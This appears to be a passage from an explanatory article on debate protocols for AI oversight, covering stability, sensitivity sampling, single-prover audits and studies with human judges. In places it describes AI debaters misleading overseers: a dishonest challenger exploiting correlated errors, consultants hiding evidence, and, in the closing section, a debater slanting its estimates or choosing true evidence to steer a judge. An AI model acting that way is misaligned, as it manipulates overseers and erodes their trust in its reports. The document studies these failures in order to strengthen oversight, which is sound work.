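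However, a dishonest challenger can now defeat some true arguments. Suppose a claim rests on 100 subclaims that must all hold, and they do. The challenger gives each a 99% chance of being true and assumes that no two of them are ever false together. The 100 1% chances of error then add up to 100%, which implies that the main claim is certainly false. The honest defender knows this is wrong, but each estimate is off by only one percentage point, so the defender gains almost nothing by challenging any one of them.

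To rule this out, the honest defender needs a *stable* way of splitting the claim, so that small error rates in the subanswers cannot add up to a large error rate in the result. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subanswer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the result has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. For the 100 subclaims, ρ is 100, because error rates of 1% can make the result wrong every time. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected a mistake in the main theorem of the paper's first version, which also defined stability differently.

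If a true claim has no stable split, the challenger can defeat it, so some correct work will fail. False claims lose on average, whether or not their splits are stable. The protocol therefore errs on the side of caution. A company might accept that in a contract review, but not if almost every contract failed.

The challenger also needs a lot of computing power. The bound on its computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each split. The factor is 4,096 for four subclaims, about a billion for ten, and about 10⁸⁹ for 99 (computed), so only narrow splits are practical. The proof shows that a good strategy of limited size exists, but nobody could run the procedure it uses to construct one, because that procedure needs the true answers. Training would have to find the strategy some other way. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning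 should be central to research on scalable oversight.

### Sampling by sensitivity

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, keep the stability condition but replace the estimates with a simpler rule. Each round of their debate has three steps:

1. The defender splits its claim into q subclaims and says which of them are true. By an aggregation rule that everybody accepted at the start, these answers must lead to the claim it is defending.
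2. The challenger calculates how easily wrong subanswers could have changed the result. If this sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, the defender loses at once.
3. Otherwise, the challenger picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate continues there.

After d rounds, the overseer judges a single leaf. The challenger never has to know which subclaim is false.

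The measure of sensitivity is *fractional block sensitivity*, which is equivalent to the stability condition in the prover-estimator protocol. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, and any set of subclaims whose reversal would change the result must weigh at least 1 in total. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight of all subclaims that meets this condition. The challenger picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight.

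Suppose the defender's claim is false. Its subanswers lead to the false claim, while the correct subanswers would lead to the true one. Reversing the wrong subanswers would therefore change the result, so together they weigh at least 1. The total weight is at most ρ, so the challenger has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one of them. The defender must then defend another false claim one level down. After d levels, when the overseer judges the leaf, the defender is still defending a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. If the defender broke a rule on the way, it has already lost.

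About ρ^d debates are therefore enough to have a good chance of catching a false claim. Checking every leaf takes q^d judgements.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that holds if a majority of the published papers on a subject are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the defender says 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the defender is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. The challenger picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about one in four, of picking one the defender is wrong about. The exact sensitivity is 66/17, or 3.88, and it approaches 4 as the number of papers grows.

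A tree with three levels of splitting like this has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. With ρ = 4, a single debate has at least a 1 in 4³ (1 in 64) chance of catching a false claim. Running 64 debates gives at least about a 64% chance of catching it, and running 191 gives at least 95%. At five minutes per leaf, 191 judgements take 16 hours, while judging every leaf would take about 81,000 hours. (The percentages and hours are computed.) Each debate also requires up to three short checks, in which the lawyer or scientist confirms that the splits along the path are valid.

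The saving depends on how clear the majority is, as these computed values for 99 subclaims show:

| What the defender claims | Wrong answers needed to change the result | Sensitivity | Sensitivity cubed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule, 99 hold | 50 | 1.98 | 8 |
| Majority rule, 80 hold | 31 | 2.58 | 17 |
| Majority rule, 66 hold | 17 | 3.88 | 59 |
| Majority rule, 55 hold | 6 | 9.17 | 770 |
| Majority rule, 50 hold | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
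| All must hold, and all 99 do | 1 | 99 | 970,299 |

In the last row, sampling saves no work. A single wrong answer changes the result, so every subclaim needs a weight of 1, and ρ equals q. The supply agreement belongs in this row because it is safe to sign only if all its parts are safe. With four parts and two levels of splitting, ρ² = 4² = 16, which is the number of leaves.

The opposite claim, that the agreement is *unsafe*, is easy to check. If the defender bases it on a particular ten-page piece, reversing the result requires reversing the answer about that piece. All the weight can go on that piece, so the sensitivity is 1 at every level and the lawyer needs to read only that piece. By this measure, the overseer can check a reported defect by following one path, but has to check the whole tree to confirm a report that there are no defects.

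Unlike in the prover-estimator protocol, the challenger's rule doesn't depend on the defender's strategy, and the guarantee holds for each question instead of on average. In a majority vote, the challenger chooses at random among the subclaims that the defender says are true, so it can handle 99 subclaims. But fragile arguments are still banned, so a defender who truthfully reports that 50 of 99 papers support a claim loses if the limit is 4. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable, because an argument that could fail on any one of 50 uncertain judgements deserves suspicion. Mathematical proofs are also fragile, since one false step can ruin them, and the prover-estimator paper suggests using programs such as Lean for them.

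### Sensitivity takes the place of fan-out

This result fits directly into the master theorem. Sampling by sensitivity replaces the fan-out a with ρ at each of the log_b n levels of splitting, so the number of leaf judgements grows as

ρ^(log_b n) = n^(log_b ρ)

If every paper in the earlier example is one 99th of the task, checking all the leaves takes effort proportional to n. With ρ = 4, the exponent falls from 1 to about 0.30, so a task ten times as large needs about twice as many judgements instead of ten times as many (computed). The break-even rule for direct checking changes from a < b^k to ρ < b^k. Confirming the splits adds at most a factor of log n, because each debate passes through log_b n splits.

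Suppose that, in the tree with 4,096 leaves and a fan-out of 4, a task passes if at least three of its four subtasks pass, and the defender says that all four do. Two of those answers must be wrong to change the result, so each subtask needs a weight of ½ and ρ is 2. The number of debates is then about 2⁶ = 64, the same as the number of leaves in a tree of the same depth with a fan-out of 2. But this rule would not suit the review of an agreement, because few buyers would sign one if only three quarters of it were safe.

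Sensitivity also gives a limited reason to trust the leaves that nobody reads. If enough of them were wrong to change the result, a random path would probably have led to a wrong one. This doesn't show that every leaf is correct. In the majority example, up to 16 of the 66 papers could be unsound without changing the result.

No other way of choosing leaves would do much better. Li and colleagues prove that if every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that reaches the right answer with probability 1 − e needs at least (1 − 2e) × ρ^d judgements. For 95% reliability in the three-level example with ρ = 4, this minimum is 58 judgements, compared with 191 for their protocol. However a checker distributes its judgements, some set of leaves that could change the result receives at most a 1/ρ^d share of them, and the errors could all be in that set. The bound holds even if the checker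 can see the entire tree and has an honest challenger to help.

The proof has two conditions. The leaf questions must all be different, because otherwise one answer could settle many leaves. The checker must also treat human judgement as a *black box*, so it can ask for a judgement but cannot work it out any other way. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires relaxing this second condition, perhaps by using structure in how people judge.

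The lower bound counts the judgements that the challenger and the overseer use together, so the AI system can still make most of them. If the challenger can predict human judgements well, it can run the 191 debates by itself and show the overseer only a leaf where it expects the overseer to disagree with the defender. The overseer then does about as little work as in doubly-efficient debate, while the challenger explores around ρ^d leaves instead of q^d.

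### When the overseer misjudges a leaf

These theorems treat the overseer's judgement of a leaf as correct by definition, so an honest defender is one that predicts what people will say. If it knows that a clause is harmless but expects lawyers to object, it has to call the clause unsafe. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead allows that the person may carry out a check wrongly. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out. Both rates have to be supplied for each application.

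Even a modest error rate matters when the overseer judges many leaves. If each judgement in the three-level majority example is wrong 5% of the time, an honest defender would lose about ten of the 191 debates, so a single lost debate would not be enough reason for the overseer to reject a claim.

It helps to repeat only the judgements that go against the defender. Allowing for flaws that the overseer misses, 201 debates give a 95% chance of reaching a real one. About ten honest answers will look wrong at first, and a majority of five more people can review each of them. The total is about 250 judgements, or 21 hours, and an honest defender loses only about 1% of the time. (These figures are computed and assume independent mistakes.)

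### One AI system instead of two

Debate also assumes that the two AI systems are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) question whether these assumptions are realistic and design protocols with a defender and no challenger.

A single AI system cannot prove every kind of answer efficiently. If the result depends on every judgement being right, the overseer has to check them all, as in a debate where every subclaim must hold. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the task is *robust*, meaning the result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the judgements are wrong.

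In their most efficient protocol for robust tasks, the defender writes down every question in the computation and its answer. It then sends a short cryptographic code that commits it to this list, so it cannot change an entry later without breaking the cryptography. It also gives a short proof that the answers on the list lead to the claimed result. Finally, the overseer picks 2/ε entries at random and checks them.

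If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the overseer has at most a 13.5% chance of missing them all. With ε = 1%, this takes 200 judgements, or about 17 hours, however large the task (computed). A random audit of 200 nodes would find errors equally often, but would not by itself show that the final answer is right. Here the proof covers how the answers are combined, and robustness ensures that the errors the audit might miss are too few to change the result.

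In the three-level majority example, debate needs fewer judgements than the single-system protocol because it never follows the subclaims that the defender already counts against its own claim. Changing the final result requires wrong answers on at least 17 in 99 subclaims at each of the three levels, or about 0.5% of all the leaves. The single-system protocol needs about 395 judgements for an 86% chance of finding a wrong leaf, while 127 debates are enough for the same chance (computed).

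Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects each answer but doesn't help when all the answers must be right. If seven lawyers judge each of the 16 pieces of the supply agreement, there are 112 judgements, and it takes four wrong votes on one piece to change the verdict. The sensitivity of the whole tree is then 28, so sampling takes more work than having one lawyer read all 16 pieces (computed).

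A second protocol needs only one judgement and doesn't require the task to be robust. It works if a polynomial of low degree (a formula built from sums and small powers) gives the answer to every question. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at very few points, so a false list of answers almost certainly fails a check at a random point. This could work for questions about a database, because a standard method can turn a database into such a polynomial. But the random point would usually not correspond to any question that a human judge, such as a lawyer, could understand.

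### Debates with real judges

Experiments with real debaters and judges are more limited than the theory. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites tests in which judges, both people and language models, were more accurate after a debate than after *consultancy*. In consultancy, the judge questions a single AI system that argues for an answer, which is wrong half the time. When the consultants were human, many of the mistakes happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

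*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that most positive findings come from tests in which the judge could not see the reference material, such as the text a question was about. A debater who can quote from a hidden text is obviously useful to such a judge. But a lawyer reviewing a contract usually has the whole contract but lacks time or expertise. The paper also warns that people may be unable to follow a long debate or distinguish the truth from a sophisticated lie. It proposes a protocol based on mediation, in which the AI systems work together to resolve their disagreement.

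Even a debate that ends with the right verdict can influence the overseer in other ways. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and an AI system can prove this honestly, but the system can also choose evidence that hints at neglected maintenance as the cause, although nobody asked about the cause. Similarly, in a contract review, a system could win every debate with true statements chosen to make the company distrust a particular supplier.

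Holland and colleagues show that a debater in the doubly-efficient protocol for uncertain judgements can slant its estimates slightly in every round with little effect on its chance of winning. No single estimate is far enough off to justify an objection, but the information the estimates convey adds up over many rounds. They propose letting the challenger also object to a slant that persists over several rounds. A longer series reveals a smaller slant, but the judge has to check every estimate in the series instead of one.
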